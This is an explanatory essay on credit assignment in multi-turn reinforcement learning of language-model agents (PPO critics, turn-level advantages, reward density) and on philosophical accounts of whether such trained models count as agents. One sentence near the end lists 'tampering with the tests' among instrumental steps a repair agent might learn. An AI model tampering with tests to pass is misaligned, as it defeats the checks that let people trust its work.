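The credit for a turn is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it, except that for the last turn the actual reward replaces the later estimate. Opening the README lowered the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.4, perhaps because it used up a turn and cluttered the context, so it gets −0.1. The correction raised the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.9, so it gets +0.5. Before the last turn, the expected reward was still below 1 because the model could have broken something, so that turn gets 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. The three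 credits add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. The intermediate values always cancel, so turn-level credit divides this difference among the turns without changing the total.

PPO is the best-known method that assigns credit like this. A second network, often called the critic, learns to estimate the values. Since the estimates may be wrong, PPO usually mixes the change in value at one turn with the changes that came later:

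δ_t = r_t + γ · V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ · A_{t+1}

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a turn's credit depends only on the change in value that immediately followed it. At λ = 1, the credit is the final reward minus the value before the turn, which relies less on the critic but brings back the noise of everything that happened afterwards. For the three turns above, with γ = 1, the credits are:

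| Turn | Value before | GRPO | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the README | 0.5 | +1 | −0.1 | +0.43 | +0.5 |
| Correct the rule | 0.4 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.59 | +0.6 |
| Finish | 0.9 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With λ = 0.9, a realistic setting, the useless first turn still gets substantial positive credit in this attempt. Training would need failed attempts that began the same way to offset that credit. Turn-level credit therefore reduces the problem with GRPO but does not always remove it.

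*VETTA* (2026) gives an example from an actual ALFWorld attempt, in which the model had to look at a book under a desk lamp. The model went to a desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp. All three steps were necessary, and they received credits of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88.

### What the value estimator has to learn

These credits are meaningful only if the estimate changes when the chance of success changes. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, pushing a box against the wrong wall can make the puzzle impossible to finish. A good estimate would drop to nearly zero right after that push, even if the model kept moving for another 20 turns. The push would then be assigned most of the blame, whereas GRPO would blame the push and the 20 pointless moves equally.

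An experiment by Ding and colleagues shows how much an early mistake can matter. They took one failed ALFWorld attempt and, at each of four points, forbade the step the model had originally taken and let it continue 50 times. When the forbidden step had begun a run of 47 unproductive steps, 24% of the continuations succeeded. For runs of 23, 11 and 4 unproductive steps, 16%, 10% and 0% succeeded.

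The estimator never receives the true values. In the simplest setup, training compares all its estimates in an attempt with the same final reward, R. It can still learn different values for different situations, because situations that usually lead to success turn up mostly in attempts with R = 1. But any one attempt favours a flat estimate. If v_1, …, v_T are the estimates and v̄ is their mean, then

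(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises differences between estimates within an attempt. In the three-turn example, the estimates 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 have an average squared error of about 0.21. If the estimator had given 0.6 all three times, the error would have been only 0.16, but the credits would have been 0, 0 and +0.4, with all the credit going to the finishing turn. The penalty makes the true values harder to learn, but not impossible, because they still give the smallest error over enough attempts.

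Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that critics do tend to produce flat estimates. They stopped a 4-billion-parameter model at various points in its answers to mathematics problems and had it continue many times from each point to measure how often it succeeded. The true chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimate hardly changed. Training the critic at only three widely spaced points in each answer made its estimates more accurate and improved the model. The experiments used single answers, so the finding may not carry over directly to multi-turn training, where each observation gives the critic new information.

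A turn can also appear to help or hurt because of luck. *RTPO* (2026) argues that the advantage of a whole attempt mixes a turn's own contribution with the situation the turn started from and chance events after it. Finer estimates have the same problem, since a good command can come just before an unrelated mistake. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives turn-level credit less weight when the outcome depends mostly on what happens later.

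### Experiments with finer credit

*Turn-PPO* compares GRPO with two versions of PPO on WebShop and Sokoban. The first version estimates a value at every token and the second only once per turn. The paper argues that token-level values are harder to learn in multi-turn tasks, because most steps add one token to the context but some add a whole page of text from the environment. Discounting also works poorly token by token. With γ = 0.99, a reward that is ten turns away keeps 90% of its weight, but one that is 1,000 tokens away keeps less than 0.01%. The models were small members of Alibaba's Qwen family, and the figures are average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks:

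| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Moving from tokens to turns helped a little in WebShop and much more in Sokoban. The larger difference is that GRPO training collapsed in three of the five cases. The experimenters tried three repairs on WebShop, and none prevented the collapse: leaving out the division by the standard deviation, removing a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and using more varied tasks in each batch. They attribute the collapse to the uniform advantage together with the noise of estimates based on a few attempts. The results fit this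 explanation but don't prove it, because PPO differs from GRPO in more than one way. In WebShop, for example, each PPO batch contained 256 different tasks and each GRPO batch only 16. In Sokoban, the two methods used the same batches, and GRPO still collapsed.

*SAPO* has the language model estimate the values itself, so it needs no second network. Before and after each turn, the software reads the estimate from the model's scores for two reserved vocabulary entries that never appear in its output. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 94.6% success with SAPO, 93.0% with turn-level PPO and 72.8% with GRPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.7%, 97.9% and 83.8%. SAPO needed about a quarter less memory and time than PPO. The correlation between its value estimates and the rewards that followed rose steadily during training.

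The same comparison includes GiGPO, which has no value estimator. It finds states that several attempts passed through and compares what happened after each choice. It reached about 87% with the smaller model, well above GRPO. This suggests that a good part of PPO's lead comes from assigning credit more finely, not just from having a value estimator.

In ordinary PPO, the critic is used only during training, so the final model may have learned to open dates.py without having any estimate of how much that improves its chances of success. In SAPO, the same weights produce both the estimate and the commands, but the model does not have to use the estimate when it chooses a command.

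### More frequent and more detailed rewards

Another way to help earlier steps is to give more information in the reward itself. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* varied how often rewards arrived in a set of simple TextWorld games. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 29% of the time before training. The experimenters trained it with PPO and with RLOO, a method without a critic that compares each attempt with the average of the others:

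| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent rewards gave the best results for both methods, but PPO gained nothing at the middle setting, so more frequent rewards are not always better. A reward for an intermediate step reflects someone's judgment that the step is worthwhile, and a poorly chosen one can lead the model away from the actual goal.

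For software repair, the guide kept the reward at the end but made it more detailed. The 8-billion-parameter model from the tool-call experiment went from 4% to 4.2% when GRPO rewarded it only for passing every test, but reached 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. GRPO's arithmetic helps explain the difference. If each attempt has a 4% chance of passing, about 85% of groups of four contain no success, so every advantage in those groups is 0 and the attempts are wasted. With the more detailed reward, a repair that fixes 2100 and breaks 2000 scores higher than one that fixes nothing. The guide reports success on these tasks as a test-suite passing ratio, which is close to what the detailed reward measures, so the comparison may favour that reward somewhat.

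Having another model judge the work was less effective. When language models wrote the tests for the reward, the trained model scored 7.2% with one judge and 9.3% with another.

### What passing the tests leaves unshaped

A reward for passing the tests does little to discourage mistakes that the model later corrects. If the model tries to open a file that doesn't exist, sees the error and then finds the correct one, its chance of passing may be no lower than before. Training then has little average effect on how often the model makes such a mistake, and the habit can persist however long training continues. Huang and colleagues add that good habits, such as writing a short script that reproduces the fault before trying to fix it, can go unrewarded for the same reason.

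Huang and colleagues used rubrics, which are written criteria for good steps. At each turn, a 36-billion-parameter model proposed several commands. A second model scored them on whether they followed a sensible workflow, brought in useful information, used what had come before and avoided errors. The software ran only the highest-scoring command. The researchers then kept the attempts that passed the tests and trained the first model to imitate them. This is simpler than the policy gradient because failed attempts are discarded, not used to make the actions in them less likely.

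On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model solved 28.0% before training and 36.6% after training on attempts selected only by the tests. With rubrics and five proposals per turn, it solved 42.6%. Compared with test-only selection, the share of attempts with an avoidable error fell from 32.7% to 27.8%, and the average number of turns fell from 35.2 to 32.0. With a stronger starting model, rubrics still raised the success rate from 48.0% to 50.6%, but they did not reduce avoidable errors compared with test-only selection.

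The rubrics also change what the model learns from. In the turn-by-turn version, the judge can see the correct repair and chooses a command before the sandbox has run it. Its choice reflects how promising the command looks, and the command's actual results affect what the model learns only through the final tests.

The policy gradient uses only the results of attempts. Suppose two attempts begin with the same command to open dates.py and the sandbox returns the same text, but one attempt passes and the other fails. Under GRPO, the passing attempt raises the probability of that command and the failing one lowers it. The updates differ only because of what happened after the command. Over many attempts, the model opens dates.py more often if doing so tends to lead to a working repair. When credit is coarse, the updates also strengthen useless steps that happened to occur in successful attempts,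 and these effects can take many more attempts to average out.

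## Learning from consequences as a condition of agency

Multi-turn training shapes a model through the consequences of its earlier outputs. Fred Dretske and Patrick Butlin both think that behaviour counts as action only if it results from a history of learning, but they disagree about what the system has to learn from. On Dretske's conditions, even a network that only labels photographs would act. Butlin also requires the system to learn from the consequences of its outputs, so the difference between single-response and multi-turn training is relevant to whether a model acts.

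### Dretske's conditions

For Dretske, an action is behaviour that a thought governs. Consider a bird that pecks at all sorts of things, including red pellets. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The pellets taste good, which strengthens the connection between that state and pecking, until the bird picks out red pellets and eats them. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the general conditions. An output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it and

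1. R-states are correlated with some feature E of the environment,
2. the system has learned to produce B when it is in an R-state, and
3. it learned this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

The third condition connects the behaviour to what the internal state is about. If the bird's visual state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would have been rewarded no more often than pecking at any other time, and the connection would not have formed. Dretske says that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird in a modest sense thinks there is a pellet in front of it. The thought must cause the behaviour because of its content, whereas a shouted warning can set off an avalanche whatever its words mean.

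The learning requirement excludes some simple systems. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks cold and switches on the heating, but its designers made that connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that tracks the season and triggers the change, but evolution made that connection. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin's partial answer is that an agent needs some independence from the information that its designers or origins built into it. He accepts that the requirement needs more defence, but grants it to Dretske for the sake of argument.

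A model that has learned to repair software seems to meet the three conditions. When an error message contains the name dates.py, some pattern of activity in the network presumably tracks that name. Training strengthens the connection between such patterns and commands to open the named file, because the fault is often in that file. Dretske might have resisted this conclusion. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in neural networks.

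### The image classifier

Butlin thinks the conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns each category a probability. The training software supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more likely. After enough images, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to output "panda". The pattern came to cause that output because of the correlation, so AlexNet satisfies all three conditions.

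Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Its function is to classify images, which it can do well or badly. But a heart also has a function, and nobody thinks a heart is an agent.

A defender of Dretske could accept that AlexNet acts, in a very thin sense, when it labels a panda. Intuitions about unfamiliar machines are weak evidence against a theory. But Butlin's case also rests on how AlexNet is trained. Its output has no effect on which image comes next, and the feedback gives the correct answer for the current image. Nothing in this training could lead the network to produce an output because of what that output would make possible.

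### The instrumental view

Butlin's alternative is the instrumental view, on which something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to particular inputs, and a process that includes learning has brought this about.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes.

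Suppose a user reports that the calendar program crashes. The model can propose a repair at once, or it can first ask for the log, which is the program's record of what it was doing before the crash. A repair proposed at once works 30% of the time, and one proposed after reading the log works 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for a working repair, and asking for the log earns nothing in itself. In the notation for expected reward, with γ as the discount factor,

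Q(start, propose) = 0.3

Q(start, ask) = 0 + γ · 0.9

Without discounting, asking is worth 0.9, all of it instrumental. With discounting, asking is still the better choice as long as γ is above 1/3. If the model asks in half of its attempts, the average reward is 0.6. Attempts that begin by asking score 0.3 above that average and the others 0.3 below it, so training makes asking more likely.

If the episode ended after the model's first output, asking would earn 0 and proposing would earn 0.3 on average. The same update rule would then train the model not to ask. The log would be as useful as before, but its usefulness would not affect the training.

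Butlin's main example of a system that meets both conditions is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games. It uses Q-learning, which changes the estimated value of a choice in proportion to the error

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where s and a are the situation and the choice made in it, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best choice in the next situation. Suppose the estimate for proposing a repair with the log in view has already reached 0.9, while the estimate for asking is only 0.2. With γ = 1, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the estimate for asking goes up, even though asking earned nothing.

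A method can qualify without estimating the value of each step in this way. Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, which records how much reward followed each choice over many attempts and then favours the choices with the highest averages. This method doesn't represent the situations that a choice leads to, but those situations affect the reward totals. GRPO is similar because it compares the final scores of whole attempts. A model trained with GRPO over several turns should therefore qualify too, even though GRPO doesn't estimate how useful a single step was, such as opening a file.

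For Butlin, an agent must have learned to produce its outputs because they contributed to success over an episode. A robot that engineers have programmed with an efficient route through a maze makes each turn because it helps with the next, but it doesn't meet this condition because the engineers worked out the route. A program that plans with a model of the environment supplied by its programmer hasn't learned anything either, so Butlin doesn't count it as an agent.

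It is harder to say which outputs of a qualifying system are actions. In the earlier example, a chance success made a model more likely to open a useless README file. At one point Butlin says an output is an action if it results from a learning process sensitive to instrumental value, which would include opening the README. Elsewhere he describes actions as outputs selected for their contribution to reward, which would exclude it, because opening the README contributed nothing. The broader wording seems preferable, because people also acquire useless habits from lucky successes, and we still say these habits are things they do.

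In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) defends the more general claim that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He treats acting for reasons as a more demanding form of agency.

### Four kinds of training

Butlin's 2022 paper discusses language models only briefly, but it states explicitly that pretraining does not produce agents. The other conclusions below come from applying the view to each kind of training.

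| Training | What the update uses | Do the model's outputs affect its later inputs during training? | Agent on the 2022 view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The token that actually came next | No, the text is fixed | No |
| Single-response training | A score for the answer | Not from one answer to the next, though each token affects the rest of its own answer | No if the whole answer is one output, arguably yes if each token is |
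| Imitation of another system's recorded trajectories | The recorded turn | No, the recording continues unchanged | No |
| Multi-turn training | The reward for an episode, including what followed each turn | Yes | Yes |

Butlin argues that pretraining gives a language model no way to learn to choose one token for the sake of later ones, because the model's predictions do not affect its later inputs. If the model predicts "red" during pretraining and the text says "brown", its next input contains "brown". The ability would be useful once the model is in use, when each token it generates becomes part of its input.

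Looking ahead is not enough for agency either. Some translation systems use beam search, which compares several ways of continuing a sentence before producing any of them. Butlin says this is not agency, because the system's output is the whole sentence, which it does not select for its effect on later inputs. He says the same about a model that looked ahead only to improve its guess at the next word.

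Knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is not enough to tell whether it acts. Trainers could use reinforcement learning to produce an ordinary text predictor by sampling a guess at each token and rewarding the guess if it matched the text. This would be a slow and noisy way to do pretraining, and the model's guesses still couldn't change the text. The model would learn from rewards without learning that one output can help a later one succeed.

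### Bandit problems and single answers

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system can pull any of several levers, each with its own unknown rate of reward, and has to find out which is best. Bandit problems are part of reinforcement learning, but Butlin says that the systems that solve them are generally not agents. Pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next, so the system can do as well as possible without exploiting any effect of its outputs on its later inputs.

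Single-response training has the same structure if a whole answer is treated as one output. The model gets a score for its answer, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. Unlike in AlexNet's training, the score doesn't reveal the correct answer, so the model has to try out different answers. But on the instrumental view, learning by trial and error is not enough for agency.

Excluding bandit problems may seem odd, because pulling a lever to get a payout looks like a clear case of doing something for its consequences. Dretske's bird also faces a kind of bandit problem if it receives one pellet at a time and each peck is rewarded immediately, yet we would normally say that it eats the pellet. Butlin could reply that the bird's way of learning also works over longer sequences, such as flying to a branch from which it can see more pellets. But so does PPO, which trainers can use for episodes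 of one turn or twenty. If this capacity were enough, single-response training with PPO would qualify. To exclude it, Butlin has to require that effects on later inputs actually influenced the training. The bird's pecking would then count as action only because the bird has also learned other things.

A system facing a bandit problem may pull an unfamiliar lever to find out how much reward it gives, which helps it choose later. This exploration seems to have the same kind of instrumental value as asking for a log, but in a standard bandit program the designers decide how much the system explores, so the system hasn't learned that exploring is useful. If a system instead practised on many sets of levers and received the results of its earlier pulls as part of its input, its pulls would affect its later inputs, and training could make it explore because exploring leads to better choices. Butlin's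 reason for excluding bandit problems would then no longer apply.

### When each token is an output

Single-response training looks different if each token counts as an output, because each token then affects the model's later inputs and the score comes only at the end of the answer. Suppose a model has to say whether 2100 is a leap year. It might answer straight away, or it might first write that 2100 divided by 400 is 5.25. The calculation doesn't answer the question, but it makes a correct answer more likely. If answers that include the calculation score better, training makes the model more likely to write it out because it helps the model reach a correct answer.

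Single-response training seems to satisfy the instrumental view. Butlin (2022) says that a language system can produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its training let its outputs affect its later inputs and it has a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Single-response training meets both conditions at the level of tokens. The added tokens bring in no information from outside the text, but Butlin's wording doesn't require that.

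Butlin returned to language models in *The Agency in Language Agents* (2025). According to the abstract, it is not obvious that systems combining language models with other software are agents, because they select their outputs by querying a language model. Millière and Buckner summarise his answer as a qualified yes, since many such systems are arguably sensitive to instrumental value, particularly those fine-tuned on human preferences or equipped with memory and reflection.

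Lecture slides on the paper, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, report Butlin's verdicts on four kinds of system:

- **Chatbots without fine-tuning** are borderline. The answer depends on whether they learn systematically enough from the text of a conversation.
- **Chatbots tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback** are agents, with a qualification. They are sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, but their training scores each response to a prompt and not the whole conversation.
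- **Generative agents** are agents. The name refers to 25 simulated characters in a virtual town. Software keeps a memory for each character and repeatedly asks a language model what the character should do next.
- **Reflexion**, in which a language model evaluates its own earlier attempts, is the clearest case, because its designers built it to extract and use information about instrumental value.

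In the log example, training on single answers could teach the model to reason before it proposes a repair, because reasoning improves the rest of the same answer. It would not teach the model to ask for the log in order to use it, because the episode would end before the log arrived.

A human rater might still give a high score to an answer that asks for the log, perhaps because the rater knows logs are useful. The model would then learn to ask, but it would learn this from the rater's belief about what asking leads to, and would learn it just as readily if that belief were wrong. With multi-turn training, the model would learn to ask only if it did better after asking than without asking.

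If tokens count as outputs, both single-response and multi-turn training can produce agents in Butlin's sense. In single-response training, a token can have instrumental value only through its effect on the rest of the answer, whereas in multi-turn training it can also have value through its effect on a test program, a file or another person's reply.

This kind of difference fits accounts on which agency comes in degrees. Millière and Buckner describe one by Dung (2024), in which agency has several dimensions. Language models do poorly on autonomy, because they wait for prompts, and on directly affecting the world. But Dung allows that they are goal-directed, even when the goal is just to predict text accurately. Butlin (2022) denies that a model trained only on prediction has goals, because such a model has not learned to do one thing for the sake of another.

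### A supervised copy

On the instrumental view, agency depends on a system's history, so two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they act. For example, a developer could train one network by multi-turn reinforcement learning, record its outputs in every situation, and train a second network to reproduce them. The second network may repair the calendar program exactly as the first does, but Butlin says that only the first is an agent.

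His reason is that the first network learned to ask for the log because its own attempts went better when it did, while the second learned to ask because the recording contained a request at that point. The second network would have learned to ask just as well if asking had been useless or even harmful. The usefulness of asking explains the second network's behaviour only through the origin of its training data.

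In practice, imitation and reinforcement learning are harder to separate. Suppose trainers have a model attempt a repair many times, keep the attempts that pass the tests and train the model to imitate them. If the tests alone select the attempts, as in one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, the first update points on average in the same direction as the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, because failed attempts contribute nothing to either. The training looks like imitation, but the model learns to ask for a log only if its own requests were followed by success. By Butlin's reasoning, this should count as learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. His verdict on the copy is more convincing when the recorded attempts came from another system.

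A model can also be trained first by imitation and then by multi-turn reinforcement learning. Butlin says that systems become agents gradually as learning comes to explain more of what they do. On this view, a model that began by copying recordings of another system's repairs would become an agent as the results of its own actions, rather than the recordings, came to explain more of its commands.

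### A frozen policy

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before people use it. Butlin considers two views of whether such a system is an agent. On the first, agents are things that can learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value, so an untrained system with a suitable learning algorithm is already an agent and stops being one when training ends. On the second, agents are things that perform actions, and actions are outputs with the right kind of cause. An untrained system is then not yet an agent, but a trained one remains an agent after its weights are frozen because its outputs still result from what it learned.

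Butlin prefers to start from actions, partly because a theory of agency needs an account of action anyway, since not everything an agent produces is an action. He also argues that history can explain why standards for success exist. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why natural selection preserved hearts. Similarly, reinforcement learning preserves dispositions because they contribute to reward over an episode. Butlin thinks this gives the whole system a goal, by which we can judge its individual outputs. A frozen policy keeps this goal because its history doesn't change.

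The verdict also fits how we would explain a particular command. If a frozen model opens dates.py, we would say it did so because opening the file named in an error message led to successful repairs in training. That explanation is the same whether or not the weights can change later.

A system can still learn when its language model's weights are frozen. The simulated characters in the virtual town change what they do as their memories accumulate, even if the language model behind them stays the same. Butlin's later criterion, as the lecture slides describe it, requires that the system modify itself in response to information about goals and so become more likely to produce outputs that help achieve them. Changes to a memory file could satisfy that. The system that learns would then include the harness as well as the language model.

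### A chance duplicate

Philosophers use the case of "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, to test theories that depend on history. Swampman walks, talks and reaches for a glass as the original would, but has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent.

Suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the same weights as those of a trained model. This is extremely unlikely but possible in principle. Both networks would output the same request for the log and, after receiving it, the same proposed repair. On the instrumental view, only the trained network acts, even though no experiment on the two networks as they are now could tell them apart.

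Many people will find this hard to accept, because if both networks respond in the same way to every log, the duplicate seems to be doing whatever the trained model is now doing. The origin of the model's weights would make no difference to someone deciding whether to give it access to a company's files, once they knew exactly how it behaves. This is a reason to judge agency by present structure, that is, by whether the system's current workings connect its outputs to their likely results.

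Butlin replies that accounts based on present causes have trouble separating AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning when it produces an output, yet their outputs have very different explanations. But the two do seem to differ in what they presently compute. DQN computes a number for each possible choice that matches the reward that will follow, while AlexNet computes numbers that match the categories of pictures. Butlin could say that only DQN's history of learning makes its numbers estimates of future reward, rather than numbers that happen to match it. That returns to Dretske's question of what makes an internal state about something, and a person who thinks that swampman has thoughts will not be persuaded.

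Research on what language models represent can help someone who wants to judge a model's agency by its present structure, but it doesn't provide a simple test. *Before the Choice* (2026) studies whether models represent the outcomes that would follow from different choices. It concludes that this capacity may support reasoning from means to ends and, on some accounts, contribute to intentional agency. Some goal-directed responses don't require the capacity, and having it isn't enough to give a model the goals, beliefs and desires that people usually associate with intentional agency.

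Another possibility is to count history only as far as it affects the system now. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a model in which an agent's actions and goals are always influenced by the history it can access, a repertoire that adapts, and its external environment. The paper concludes that the language models of the time were not yet agents, and suggests combining the design of the generative agents with added modules for carrying out tasks. Its model focuses on history that a system can still draw on, while Butlin's view also counts a past the system keeps no record of, as long as that past explains its outputs.

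Real models are rarely like swampman, who has the present structure of an agent without any of the history. Nobody finds working weights by luck, so a history of multi-turn training is good evidence that a model has structure that responds to instrumental value. The two approaches give different answers more often for supervised copies, because developers do train models on recordings of other models. If we judge by present structure, a copy that has picked up the original's way of connecting commands to results can act as much as the original does.

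### Whether the system would adapt

In a related account that does not depend on a system's past, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

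Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are then

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

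so it should go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the figures swap. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that has the chance to learn about such a change, for example through repeated trials, will start going left. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a formal procedure. They treat the rule behind each variable as something an experimenter can change, and then check whether the rule behind the mouse's choice changes in response.

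The procedure can also distinguish what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. The online summary of *Discovering Agents* notes that if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice. Similarly, if every log came back blank, a system that had learned to request logs only because they help with repairs would stop asking, provided it had the chance to learn about the change.

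This account differs from Butlin's on frozen policies. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater altered to cool the room. An existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy generally does not count, because its weights no longer change.

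Butlin thus starts from the same fact as Kenton and colleagues, that training is what responds to consequences. Butlin takes this to explain why the model's outputs are actions, while Kenton and colleagues take it to show that the agent includes the training. Drawing the boundary their way helps locate the source of goal-directed behaviour, but it is awkward as an answer to who repaired the calendar. If a plumber would have picked a larger rock for a wider pipe, the rock and the plumber together are a system that adapts, and the obvious conclusion is that the plumber is the agent. A reader commenting on the summary of *Discovering Agents* makes a similar point, that most people think of agents as physical systems, so it is odd to treat a system together with the history of its creation as an agent.

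The definition also differs in allowing an agent to face only a bandit problem. Kenton and colleagues' minimal example of an agent is the mouse, which chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. If someone puts it back in the middle square after each trial, its choice doesn't affect the next trial, so it faces a bandit problem. Single-response training is also an adaptive process by this standard, because if raters began to prefer short answers, training would produce a model that gives short answers. On this definition, multi-turn training widens the range of effects to which the process can adapt, but agency does not begin with it.

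*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later account in the same tradition, adds that freedom and influence come in degrees. A thermostat can set only the heater's output, while a person can choose from many physical and verbal actions. A language model that millions of people use has more influence than one that only its developers use. But influence does not imply adaptation, since a chatbot may affect millions of readers even if what happened to them after an answer played no part in its training.

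It is less clear that language models with frozen weights fail the definition. Kenton and colleagues include humans partly because it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that their actions now have different effects, and the same is true of a language model. If the prompt explains that asking for the log now deletes it, a capable model may stop asking, with no change to its weights. Whether its policy has changed depends on whether "policy" means the function from all possible contexts to outputs, which is the same, or the rule the model follows for the rest of the episode, which is different. Kenton and colleagues allow that what counts as a decision depends on how the modeller chooses the variables, and the phrase "in general" leaves room for frozen systems that adapt in this way. The comment makes the related criticism that agents capable of reflection can switch policy after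 a single event.

### Room for intermediate steps

According to one argument, the more steps a training objective leaves open, the more room there is for instrumental behaviour, which is worthwhile only because of what it leads to. In a game that takes thousands of moves to win, with a reward only at the end, a successful policy consists almost entirely of moves that earn nothing in themselves. A text predictor is graded on each token immediately, so it has no intermediate steps to take in its surroundings before the grade arrives. Accounts that only sort systems into agents and non-agents are little help in judging how strongly a kind of training favours instrumental behaviour.

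The earlier debate about the word "agent" included a version of this idea, that distant rewards constrain a model less than prediction does. But a longer task doesn't by itself give the model more freedom. Suppose a model predicts a long passage and its score depends on how well the prediction matches a fixed text. The model gains almost nothing by choosing an unlikely word now to make the rest easier to predict, because its choice doesn't change the text it has to match. If a critic instead scores whatever passage the model writes, early words can set up later ones that score well, so the model has a reason to choose them for what follows. Both tasks are equally long, but only in the second do the model's outputs help determine what a good continuation would be.

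Multi-turn tasks usually allow many different sequences of actions. If a repair takes six turns before the final tests and there are ten sensible commands at each turn, there are a million possible sequences, and the reward separates them only by whether the tests pass. Some sequences include instrumental steps, such as asking for a log or tampering with the tests, while others include useless ones, such as opening files unrelated to the fault. The argument gives reason to think instrumental behaviour is more likely, but only an examination of the trained model can show how much of its behaviour is instrumental.

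Two kinds of multi-turn training can also differ as much as single-response and multi-turn training do. Suppose trainers notice that logs are useful and add a reward of 0.5 for asking for one. The model will learn to do this sooner, because it no longer has to discover what asking leads to. But part of the value of asking now comes from the added reward, so the model might keep asking even if every log came back blank.

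## Correcting course while acting

The guidance condition requires a system to control what it is doing at a given moment. A system can fail to do this even if it has learned from the consequences of its outputs.

### The nervous climber

Donald Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. He never chose to let go or did so intentionally. Yet his desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his hands to loosen, which is all that a simple version of Davidson's own theory of action requires.

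Philosophers call this problem causal deviance, because the right mental states produce the right movement in the wrong way. Something similar could happen with a language model. Suppose a model reasons at great length about deleting an old log to free up disk space. The harness saves this reasoning to the same disk, the disk fills up, and a cleaning program removes the oldest file, which is the log. The model's reasoning led to the deletion, but the model didn't delete the log.

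The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to exclude such cases. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith require behaviour to be sensitive to feedback to count as action. If the rope had been sticky, a climber who was letting go on purpose would have pulled his hands away harder, while the nervous climber's hands would have loosened in the same way. In the disk example, the cleaning program would have removed the log even if the model had concluded that the log should stay.

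Harry Frankfurt gave a related answer in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He thought that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening, whereas theories like Davidson's try to identify an action by what came before it. Frankfurt called behaviour purposive if its course adjusts to make up for interference and the adjustments have a different explanation from the interference. A stream that bends round a fallen rock doesn't meet this test, because the rock explains both the blockage and the bend.

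Guidance doesn't require reasons or plans. In Frankfurt's example, a spider walking across a table directly controls how its legs move, and those movements serve to take it from one place to another. Frankfurt concluded that the difference between doing something and having it happen is the same for spiders as for people, so it cannot depend on abilities that only people have. Guidance is therefore a natural candidate for minimal agency.

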